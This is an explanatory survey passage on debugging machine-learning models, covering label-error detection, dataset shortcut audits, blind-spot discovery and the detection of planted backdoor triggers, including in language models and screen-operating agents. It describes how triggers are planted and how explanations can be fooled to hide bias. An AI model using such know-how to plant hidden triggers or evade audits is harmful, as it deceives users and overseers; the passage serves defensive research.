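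Many studies, including *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), instead report the AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a mislabelled example ranks above a clean one. If the remaining 40 flips are spread evenly over the other 900 places, the AUC in this example is about 0.78. A reviewer with time for only 100 checks will care more about the 60 flips found in the first 100 places.

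Koh and Liang ran the test on a simple spam filter, trained on 4,147 emails, that looked only at which words each email contained. They flipped 10% of the labels and simulated a reviewer who corrected every flipped label she came to. Over 40 repeats, she found the flips fastest when she checked the emails with the highest self-influence first, less quickly when she started with the highest loss, and slowest when she checked at random.

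### Cheaper ways to find the same errors

Loss is an important baseline because training already calculates it. The spam result favours influence functions, but it comes from a small, simple model, and more recent results on image networks are less clear.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 20% of them random wrong labels. They ranked the pictures by how much each one harmed the network's predictions on 5,000 other pictures with verified labels. One method, LiSSA, approximates the formula above. Another, TracIn, leaves out the Hessian and adds up products of gradients from several points during training. The researchers measured harm as a higher loss, a lower output for the correct class, or a smaller margin between that output and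 the highest output for any other class. The table gives the percentage of checked pictures that had wrong labels.

| Method | Measure of harm | First 1% | First 5% | First 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TracIn | Loss | 81.0 | 69.0 | 53.7 |
| TracIn | Output | 97.0 | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| LiSSA | Loss | 96.4 | 79.8 | 65.1 |
| LiSSA | Output | 99.5 | 70.8 | 49.2 |
| LiSSA | Margin | 99.2 | 94.0 | 78.1 |
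| Random order | – | 19.4 | 19.1 | 19.7 |

Changing the measure from loss to output greatly improved the first 10% of TracIn's ranking but made LiSSA's worse. Removing the first 10% of TracIn's ranking and retraining raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with output, but by only 1.1 with loss. TracIn with loss had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing, even though 81% of the first 450 pictures in its ranking were mislabelled. Many of the other mislabelled pictures must have been near the bottom.

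Two rankings can also differ when both are accurate. Li and colleagues calculated influence exactly on a simpler model and found that ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them more weight. A developer therefore has to decide which effect she wants to know about before comparing methods for estimating it.

Li and colleagues did not compare these methods with a ranking by training loss. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) tested many such rankings that take little compute, but no influence functions. They let each method flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, then measured the share of wrong labels it missed. By this measure, the hypothetical ranking that found 60 of 100 flipped labels would miss 40%.

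The simplest ranking used each picture's loss at the end of training. The most reliable one averaged the network's predicted probabilities over all of training, then compared the average for the assigned label with the highest average among the other labels. Averaging helps because networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, at which point the loss on those labels falls and no longer reveals them.

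| Pictures and type of error | Wrong labels | Missed by final loss | Missed by averaged margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, each class confused with one other | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10, real labelling errors | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% |
| Clothing, real errors | 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Food, real errors | 19% | 43.8% | 35.1% |

On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels randomly flipped, the final loss missed 9% of the errors, so 91% of the pictures it flagged were mislabelled. TracIn's best result was 83%, even though it checked half as large a share of the pictures and errors are usually more concentrated near the top of a list. TracIn also needed 5,000 verified labels. The networks and training schedules differed, so the figures do not prove that loss is better. But given these results, a developer has little reason to use influence functions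 before trying the rankings that need less computation.

The table also shows that random flips make the task look too easy. A random flip may label a frog as a lorry, but people tend to confuse things that look alike. The lower error rate may explain part of the difference in the third row. But in a noisier version of those real labels, with 40% wrong, the averaged margin missed 12.6%, compared with 5.7% when half the labels were random flips. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on both random errors and errors from imperfect labelling rules.

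Doing well on the label-flipping test is also weak evidence that an influence score is faithful. *Integrated Influence* (2025) compared several attribution methods on mislabelled digits and photographs and found similar AUCs for all of them, so the test may not separate good estimates from poor ones. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* reports that scores from untrained networks beat a random ranking in one of its tests. This is a warning sign, just as it is when a heat map barely changes after the model's weights are scrambled.

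Influence functions have a clearer advantage when a developer wants to trace a particular behaviour. Li and colleagues took a set of science questions with answers and written explanations, corrupted some of the answers and some of the explanations, and fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on the result. Ranking training examples by their influence on the answer found corrupted answers well, with average precision between 0.64 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Ranking them by influence on the explanation scored only 0.11 to 0.13 for the same errors. Corrupted explanations were easier to find using the explanation, with one method scoring 0.60 that way and 0.24 using the answer. A developer could therefore find either flaw, but only by tracing the part of the output that corresponds to it.

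### The spike at age 38

Besides wrong labels, training data can contain badly filled-in columns. No ranking of single records will reveal such a column, but a chart of how the model uses it might. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists would notice such flaws. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then planted examples in US census data from 1994 and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000.

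Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each used one of two tools to explore the data and a model. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each column, so a person can inspect each one. Five used SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides credit for a prediction among the columns using a rule from game theory.

| Planted flaw | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
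| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing values | Replaced age with the average, 38, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal employees among three names for the same employer | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant columns | Included education twice, as words and as numbers | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |

In total, participants noticed these flaws 11 times out of a possible 44. That is a poor result, because the researchers asked about each affected column and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or wanting to test further. Participants did better on two other problems, but the questions about those came closer to revealing the problem. When asked directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, ten doubted it, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to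 improve the model.

The researchers had inserted a false age of 38 only for high earners, so the age leaked the answer and the model's predictions spiked at 38. One participant saw the spike and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The explanation correctly showed that the model associated 38 with high earnings, but the data contained the same association, so comparing the explanation with the data could not expose the flaw. The participant needed to ask why people of 38 should earn so much more than people of 37.

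Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the column names rearranged so that the least important columns appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it or to call it unready for use. Across the survey, only 18% rated the model as unready and 14% were neutral. One respondent explained a chart linking widowhood to high income by supposing that widowed people inherit money.

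The two studies show that people often don't challenge a visible flaw in a chart, even when they work with data for a living. Neither study included a group without the tools, so the results don't establish whether the charts helped or hindered.

Distrusting an explanation tool can be as unhelpful as trusting it too much. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on records of the Titanic's passengers. The novices tended to accept its charts as the truth. The experts were more sceptical, but several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly recognised that SHAP was not at fault.

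### From a strange chart to its cause

Someone who does question the spike still has to find its source. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a system that records every step used to prepare the training data. The system uses SHAP to find influential columns, and influence functions or TracIn to find influential rows, then traces them back through that record. In the census data, a developer could trace the age column back to the step that replaced some values with 38. She could then correct that step and check whether the spike disappeared, which is a better repair than deleting suspicious rows one by one.

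PROXAI starts from an odd result, so it would not help the participants who thought the spike made sense. But it directs attention to a shared cause, which seems to be what developers want. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who used or built machine-learning systems, mostly in fields such as health care and recruitment, then surveyed 31 model developers. The developers generally preferred to learn about the influence of groups of examples rather than single ones. They also wanted stable results and tools that let them follow their own hunches while debugging.

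Most research has concentrated on single examples, partly because the mathematics is simpler. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found the effect of removing one example from a modern network's training set to be statistically insignificant. The false ages show why groups matter. Removing one person listed as 38 would hardly change the spike, because hundreds of others would remain.

### Auditing the data before training

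Artefacts of data collection also affect groups of records, and a developer can look for them before training a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built a tool called G-AUDIT for this purpose. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) tested it on images, text and tables.

G-AUDIT scores each recorded attribute $A$, such as a patient's sex or the year of an image, in two ways. Its *utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label $Y$:

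$$\text{MI}(A; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The tool adjusts the result for chance and for the number of categories. An attribute's *detectability* is how well a model can recover it from the input. To measure this, the tool trains a separate model to predict the attribute and calculates $\text{MI}(A; \hat{A})$, where $\hat{A}$ is the prediction. An attribute can serve as a shortcut only if it scores above zero on both measures, because a model cannot use an attribute it cannot detect and gains nothing from one unrelated to the label.

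If cancer is more common in older patients, a model might guess a patient's age by recognising cancer, and the second score would then overstate how detectable age is. To prevent this, G-AUDIT trains separate predictors for malignant and benign images when the disease causes what the image shows.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign:

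| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original size of the image were the most likely shortcuts, probably because they indicate which clinic or camera an image came from. They remained detectable even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. Skin colour was fairly detectable but did not help predict the label, so it was not a useful shortcut. A model could still work less well on some skin colours than on others.

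A utility of 0.05 is small. If two clinics each supplied half the images, and half of all the lesions were malignant, it would mean that about 63% of lesions were malignant at one clinic and 37% at the other. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added an obvious artificial mark with the same utility, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the mark's association with malignancy was reversed. The classifier's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since real clues are harder to detect and seldom reverse completely.

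In 5,201 extracts from medical notes used to test for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of the three tasks. In the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature that appeared as a negative number. If staff measure some things less often in certain patients, a missing value can help predict who dies.

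An audit finds shortcuts that are available to a model, but cannot show which ones a particular model uses. The developer still has to test the trained model, for example by changing the attribute and checking whether the answer changes. However, she can run the audit before training, and its results apply to every model trained on the same data for the same task. The audit can also catch marks too faint to notice in a heat map. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, reports that it reliably identified nearly imperceptible planted artefacts in a study involving hundreds of trained models.

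G-AUDIT's main limitation is that it scores only recorded attributes. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, describes a model trained on images from a general clinic and from a cancer clinic where staff often place a ruler beside a tumour. If the records do not mention rulers, G-AUDIT cannot score them, though it might flag the clinic. A heat map could at least highlight the ruler. An expert also has to interpret the scores, because a genuine symptom would also have high utility and high detectability.

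### Inputs unlike the training data

Even a model trained on clean data can fail on unfamiliar inputs after release. Detectors for such inputs give each new input a score, such as its distance from the training examples in the network's activations, and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Explanations usually have no such threshold, and a heat map can look sensible even when the input is unfamiliar. For example, Adebayo and colleagues' digit network produced a heat map that showed the outline of a shirt. A ranking of training examples also always has a top result, even when the input is unlike any of them.

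An explanation can alert a developer to a problem if the developer measures how unusual it is. Hasić and colleagues did this using a set of reference inputs, but they were looking for rare shortcuts rather than unfamiliar inputs. Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Koh and Liang compared explanations with a detector built to find unfamiliar inputs, so we can't tell from their studies how many such inputs a developer would miss by relying on explanations.

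Koh and Liang showed that influence functions can help diagnose such a failure afterwards. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, using about 20,000 records with 127 columns. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the 21 who had not returned, leaving four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. Its weights were little help in finding the cause, since 14 columns had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when the researchers ranked the training examples by their influence on one of the errors, the four remaining children came first, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The researchers started from a child whom the model had already misclassified, so they could not have used this search to predict the error.

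## Rare failures, planted triggers and adversarial inputs

With edge cases, a developer often has no known error to start from, as Koh and Liang had with the misclassified children. The term "edge case" also covers three different problems, which an invented classifier of road signs can illustrate:

- **Blind spot:** a coherent subgroup of inputs on which the model does much worse than elsewhere. The classifier misreads snow-covered signs because few training pictures had snow.
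- **Planted trigger** (also called a trojan or backdoor): a feature that somebody has secretly trained the model to respond to. The classifier reads any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit.
- **Adversarial input:** an input that somebody has altered to make an untampered model fail. Slight changes to the pixels turn "stop" into "give way", though a person sees no difference.

The developer needs a description of the failing group in the snow case. In the sticker case, she needs to learn of a feature that may not appear anywhere in her data, and in the case of the altered stop sign, she needs a warning about one particular picture.

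### How programs group errors

Misclassified pictures are easy to find when the pictures have labels. It is harder to find out what they have in common. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, compared programs that look for common features without help from a person. These programs work in up to three steps:

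1. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. A program called Spotlight uses the network under test for this. Domino uses CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, and Barlow uses a network trained to resist adversarial changes.
2. Some programs shorten the lists. Domino cuts them to 128 numbers. PlaneSpot, the researchers' own program, cuts them to two, which places every picture on a flat map.
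3. The program searches for groups of neighbouring pictures with many errors.

PlaneSpot also uses the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, which separates similar-looking pictures that the model handles differently. It then ranks the groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A group of 40 pictures with 30 errors scores 22.5, while a group of five pictures that are all wrong scores 5.

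A high error rate does not prove that a group is a blind spot. Any handful of misclassified pictures has an error rate of 100%, even if they have nothing else in common. A coherent group can also mislead. If a model is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, a program that returns only the misclassified 10% makes the model look as if it always fails on such pictures.

### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

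Plumb and colleagues therefore built a test, SpotCheck, in which they knew every blind spot. It generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text, varying features such as size, colour and texture. They train each network to detect whether a picture contains a square. To create a blind spot, they choose a combination of features, such as a square with a circle, and mislabel every training picture that has it. They made 100 networks with one to three blind spots each, and checked that accuracy was about 99% outside the blind spots and near zero inside them.

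Each program could return up to ten groups. A group *belongs* to a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's pictures come from it. A blind spot is *covered* if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its pictures. The two rates are then

$$\text{discovery rate} = \frac{\text{blind spots covered}}{\text{all blind spots}} \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = \frac{\text{groups that belong to no blind spot}}{\text{groups returned}}$$

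Suppose a network has two blind spots, A with 20 pictures and B with 10, and a program returns three separate groups of ten pictures:

| Group | Pictures from A | Pictures from B | Other pictures | Belongs to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | Neither |

Groups 1 and 2 together contain 17 of A's 20 pictures, or 85%, so they cover A, but nothing covers B. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3. If both thresholds were 50% instead of 80%, group 3 would belong to B and cover it, so the discovery rate would be 1 and the false discovery rate 0. The rates therefore mean little without the thresholds.

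The researchers also tried real photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and created blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in the same way, but lowered both thresholds to 50%. They could not calculate a false discovery rate, because a network trained on photographs may have natural blind spots that nobody has listed.

| Program | Discovery rate, drawn shapes | False discovery rate, drawn shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
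| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Even the best program missed about half of the blind spots on photographs, despite the easier thresholds. The false discovery rates for drawn shapes also make the programs look somewhat better than they were, because the researchers left out any network for which a program had found no blind spot. This omission matters most for Barlow, which found the fewest blind spots.

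### What made blind spots harder to find

Every program did worse as the number of blind spots in a network rose from one to three. The discovery rate fell and the false discovery rate rose, and a common mistake was merging two blind spots into one group. Earlier tests mostly used networks with a single blind spot, so they probably made the programs look better than they were. Missing a blind spot can also do harm later. Plumb and colleagues cite work in which techniques for fixing one blind spot often made the model worse on others.

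Blind spots defined by more features were harder to find for every program except Spotlight. They are also rarer, since fewer pictures have all the features. All the programs were less likely to find a blind spot that depended on whether the square was above the middle of the picture. The kind of feature affected programs that described pictures with an outside network more than those that used the network under test.

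A program's settings are hard to choose in practice. Two settings of Spotlight did almost equally well on average, but differed in how well they found more and less specific blind spots. The researchers tuned each program on 20 extra networks whose blind spots they knew, which a developer cannot do for her own model.

With photographs, the effects of the number and specificity of blind spots were hard to separate, because networks given more blind spots were less likely to learn the specific ones. The researchers trained more sets of networks, holding one factor constant, and both trends remained. They did not settle whether blind spots made with wrong labels resemble natural ones. A near-total failure on a subgroup is probably easier to detect than a moderate drop in accuracy.

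### Failing subgroups described in words

A developer given a group of pictures must still guess what they share. Newer programs instead describe every picture in words first, then look for descriptions that go with errors. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) had a GPT model propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole picture, then label each picture with them. Their program then checked combinations of three attributes and reported those on which performance was at least 20 percentage points below average.

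For pictures of five kinds of bear, it reported 1,086 failing subgroups for one classifier, 499 for CLIP and 384 for a third model. One of the first classifier's subgroups was white teddy bears that were not holding anything, which it confused with polar bears. A developer could act on that description, but a thousand such descriptions would be too many to act on.

Some of the failing subgroups may also be due to chance, because the program keeps combinations with as few as ten pictures. A classifier that is right 78% of the time will get five or fewer right in about 5% of random groups of ten, and a score that low counts as failing. Among several thousand small combinations, chance alone could produce hundreds of failing subgroups.

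Chen and colleagues provide better evidence by using the subgroups to choose extra training data. The table compares this with adding the same amount of randomly chosen data. The three tasks use different scores, all with a maximum of 1.

| Task | Original model | Random extra data | Data chosen by HiBug2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying bears | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| Estimating people's poses | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
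| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |

Random data produced more than half of the improvement for the bears but hardly helped for cars and pedestrians, where most of the improvement came from choosing data by subgroup.

*UNBOX* (2026) describes failing subgroups using only a classifier's output probabilities. On Waterbirds, the dataset where the background predicts the type of bird, it reached 88.6% accuracy on the worst group, competitive with methods that also use the model's internals or data. Like the repair scores for shortcuts, this figure measures the description and the correction together. *CB-SLICE* (2026) raises another objection to programs that use an outside model to describe errors, which is that the description may be wrong or biased because the outside model has no connection to the logic of the model under test. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a benchmark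 in which experts marked failing subgroups among the real errors of object detectors and a segmentation model, so researchers can now compare some descriptions with natural failures.

### Patterns that chance could produce

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, address the problem of accidental patterns directly, using language models. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. For each property $g$ it computes the difference in error rates

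$$\text{lift}(g) = \text{err}(g = 1) - \text{err}(g = 0)$$

It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the questions to see how large a difference chance can produce. A property whose difference stands out from these chance results must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on separate questions.

In one test, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in documents made of linked tables. Its error rate was 65% when the search needed three lookups and 7.5% when it needed one. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which also involved long searches. On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, it confirmed no patterns.

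That does not show that the model has no blind spots on those benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes, with 115 to 160 questions, and planted one real pattern in each. When the error rates differed by 5 to 15 percentage points, JANUS confirmed the pattern less than 10% of the time. Confirming it in 80% of simulations required a difference of about 36 points or more. A developer with a few hundred test questions can therefore expect to find only severe blind spots this way, however good the list of properties is.

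The list also covers only the questions she has. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a program to find weaknesses that no one has put in a test set, by asking a model increasingly demanding questions about pictures.

### Why triggers make good tests

Unlike with a blind spot, researchers who plant a trigger know exactly which part of the input causes the error. They stamp a pattern on some training pictures and change their labels to a chosen class. The trained network behaves normally unless the pattern appears. If adding a yellow square changes its output from "harvester" to "tench", a kind of fish, then the square's pixels caused the change, and a faithful heat map should mark them.

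Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used this idea to test seven feature attribution methods. They planted triggers in 36 networks of three designs, varying the trigger's size, position, colour, shape and texture. For each of 100 test pictures, they drew a box around the region that a method marked and scored it in two main ways:

- **Overlap:** how closely the box matches the trigger, from 0 to 1, measured as in Hasić and colleagues' test.
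- **Recovery rate:** the share of pictures that return to their true class when the original pixels replace everything in the box.

No method had an average overlap above 0.80 on any network. The plain gradient did especially poorly on large triggers. On one design, with a square trigger in the corner, its recovery rate fell from 73% to 24% as the trigger's width grew from 20 to 60 pixels, because the heat maps marked little more than the edges of the large squares.

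LIME had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 networks that had several triggers, and the researchers concluded that it was the only method to reveal the whole trigger. But the two scores sometimes conflicted. On one network with corner triggers of different shapes, LIME's recovery rate was 100% but its overlap was only 0.17, which suggests that its box was far larger than the trigger. A box around the entire picture would also restore every answer, but it wouldn't show a developer where the trigger was.

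Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, limited this advantage by replacing the same share of pixels for every method, starting with the highest-scoring ones. They also used faint triggers blended into the picture. Methods based on gradients tended to do best, while methods such as integrated gradients were steadier across datasets. More visible triggers were no easier to locate. This is surprising because Clark and colleagues found that heat maps mark a conspicuous watermark whether or not the network relies on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network learns an obvious trigger so easily that its weights need little adjustment.

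### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

A heat map can mark a trigger only if the developer has a picture that contains it. Even with such pictures, most of the 16 attribution methods that Casper, Li and colleagues tested in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) had trouble beating a simple edge detector at marking triggers. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

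The researchers then tested feature synthesis, which needs no picture of the trigger. In a typical version, a program pastes a random patch into many pictures and adjusts it step by step to raise the network's output for a chosen class. If the patch for "bullfrog" comes to resemble a smiley face, the developer has something to test. The researchers planted 12 triggers in one ImageNet network, four of each type:

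| Type of trigger | Example | How often the example worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pasted patch | A smiley face turns any picture into "bullfrog" | 95.8% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin turns any picture into "ice cream" | 100% |
| Natural object | A fork in the picture turns it into "cicada" | 30.8% |

The study tested nine synthesis methods, two of them new, with 1,000 participants. Nine groups of 100 people each saw images from a different method, and a tenth group of 100 saw images from all nine. For each trigger, participants used the synthesised images to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

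The best single method led people to the right answer 49% of the time. The most successful methods adjusted the inner values of an image generator instead of individual pixels, which produces patches that look more like objects. Showing people all the images together worked slightly better than any single method, though the difference could be due to chance. No method was generally successful at revealing the style triggers, although these triggers worked on 82–100% of pictures.

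Real debugging would be harder than this test. The participants had a list that included the right answer, and the researchers had already chosen the class for the synthesis program to investigate. A developer would have no such list and wouldn't know which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to investigate. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults.

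A competition the following year improved on these results. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry set a new record on the 12 triggers, and two of the five entries also identified all four secret ones: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Across the original benchmark and the competition, people could find every patch and natural object with at least one method, but styles remained hard to find.

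Both entries that found all four secret triggers used methods that can compare the tampered network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, scores named concepts, much as TCAV does, and lists those that affect the tampered network more than the clean one. This suits a developer who suspects that someone has altered a public model and can still download the original, but not one who trained the only copy, because she has no clean network to compare it with.

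### Where trigger tests stand now

The US intelligence research agency IARPA began a programme on finding planted triggers in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes working backwards from a model to its trigger as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights was faster but worked much less well on large models. Methods developed for images often failed on text.

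The programme also found that models develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker might exploit these like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues describe finding trojans in large language models as an unsolved problem. There are too many possible texts to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Researchers now also test investigators on hidden behaviours trained into language models, which a later section covers.

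Researchers also use planted triggers to test methods that rank training examples, because they know which examples taught the model to respond to the trigger. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), 1% of the training pictures had a tiny black-and-white grid and a wrong label. Given a test picture with the same grid, the best method retrieved those training pictures almost perfectly.

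Li and colleagues made the task harder by using a language model whose trigger worked only in certain kinds of prompt. A ranking had to place the examples that taught the full condition above harmless ones that merely contained the trigger. TracIn's average precision was 0.87 when it measured influence on the answer and 0.48 when it measured influence on the loss. Removing the top 10% of examples in the better ranking and retraining the model cut the trigger's success from about 81% to 5%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary prompts. Ranking by similarity picked out harmless examples with the trigger about twice as often as random choice did.

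Retraining or intervening in this way matters because a high score alone does not show that a feature controls the behavior. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a feature could rank high for a language model's triggered switch to French because it helped produce French words, even if changing it did not control the switch.

### Recognising an altered input

An adversary who cannot touch the training data can still alter the model's input. One of Casper and colleagues' new methods searches 265,457 ordinary picture fragments for ones that make a network misclassify another picture when pasted into it. For example, adding a cat can make the network label a photocopier as a printer. When the original and target classes were similar, 6.9% of the selected fragments worked at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of fragments cut from pictures of the target class. When the classes were unrelated, such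 as clothing and traffic, only one fragment in 1,000 did. The fragments help a developer learn about her model's weaknesses in advance, but they do not identify a particular incoming picture as an attack.

A program can sometimes flag a planted trigger. *IDEA* (2026) monitors agents that look at a computer's screen to operate it, and checks whether one region of the screen dominates the agent's decision. The researchers tested it with five families of planted triggers, including pop-ups and small patches. Among the steps that passed an initial filter, it raised an alarm on 91–100% of those with a trigger and 13–17% of those without one.

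The marked region helped locate patch and pop-up triggers. At a stricter alarm threshold, its centre fell inside the trigger in at least 86% of correct alarms for both types, but in only 49% for triggers that affected the text the agent typed. The region seldom matched the trigger's full extent. An operator could use it to decide where to look, but most alarms would be false on a system where attacks are rare.

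Judging heat maps by eye is harder, and neither *IDEA* nor Lin and Yang's trigger tests measured how well people do it. A strange map may come from an attack, an unfamiliar input or a poor explanation method. A normal-looking map doesn't rule out an attack either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) that an attacker can change a network's answer while keeping its explanation close to that of an unaltered picture.

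Small changes to the input can also produce largely different explanations, as in earlier work cited by Lin and colleagues. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered pictures too slightly for people to notice and left the network's answer the same, yet the heat maps changed substantially. A developer who sees the heat map move from a tumour to the edge of a scan therefore cannot conclude that the diagnosis now depends on the edge. She can repeat the explanation on several slightly altered copies of the scan and treat a highlighted area that disappears as weak evidence.

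Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer can build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations do not show the bias. A method's detection rate on planted defects therefore applies only to defects that nobody has tried to hide from it. This matters more to a bank buying a model from a supplier than to a developer checking her own. The bank has good reason to investigate if an explanation shows that the model relies on race, but if the explanation shows nothing, the bank still needs to compare the model's decisions for similar applicants of different races.

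## Whether people with explanations find the fault

An explanation can contain evidence of a fault without anyone finding the fault, because somebody has to notice the evidence and work out what it means. For example, Cardozo and colleagues' classifier detected faulty networks from heat maps in which a person would see nothing obviously wrong. Or suppose a heat map marks the hospital tag on every X-ray, but only one developer in five notices. The map would get a perfect score for matching the tag, even though the other four developers would release the model.

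Most research stops at such scores. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainability, of which only 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. Their keyword search may have missed some, but it would have to have missed a great many for such studies to be common.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether an explanation's computed scores predict how people judge it. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with the help of eight versions of SHAP. The researchers also computed standard scores for the explanations, such as faithfulness and sparsity, which is high when a few features get most of the credit. Better scores did not go with higher ratings for clarity or confidence. People felt less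 confident with sparse explanations, even though these are supposed to be easy to read.

To learn whether an explanation exposes a fault, researchers have to count how many people find the fault. Ratings of clarity and confidence are not enough because they are opinions, and people can be confident in a wrong answer.

### What a sound study needs

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats debugging and auditing as decision problems. Researchers have to specify what might be true, what answers the investigator can give, how much each answer is worth and what information she receives. In the paper's auditing example, the truth is a bias in the training data, and the answer is the bias that the investigator names. Researchers can judge an answer right or wrong only if they already know the fault, so they usually plant it themselves.

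The study also needs a group without explanations, because people may find the fault anyway. In the 54-person study of dog-breed classifiers, many did so from the models' wrong answers. Another group can receive sham explanations unrelated to the model, to check whether any extra material makes people look harder.

A study also needs a sound model for comparison. Suppose that one model relies on the hospital tag, and 60 of 100 developers with heat maps blame the tag, compared with 45 of 100 without maps. If a second model does not use the tag, but 20 of 100 developers with maps blame it, compared with 5 of 100 without, then the maps raised suspicion of the tag by 15 percentage points whether or not the model used it.

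Participants should resemble the people who will use the explanations, and researchers should measure whether participants detect the model's defects, not whether they trust the model. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Researchers relying on trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that those people had missed the bias.

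### A fault printed on the screen

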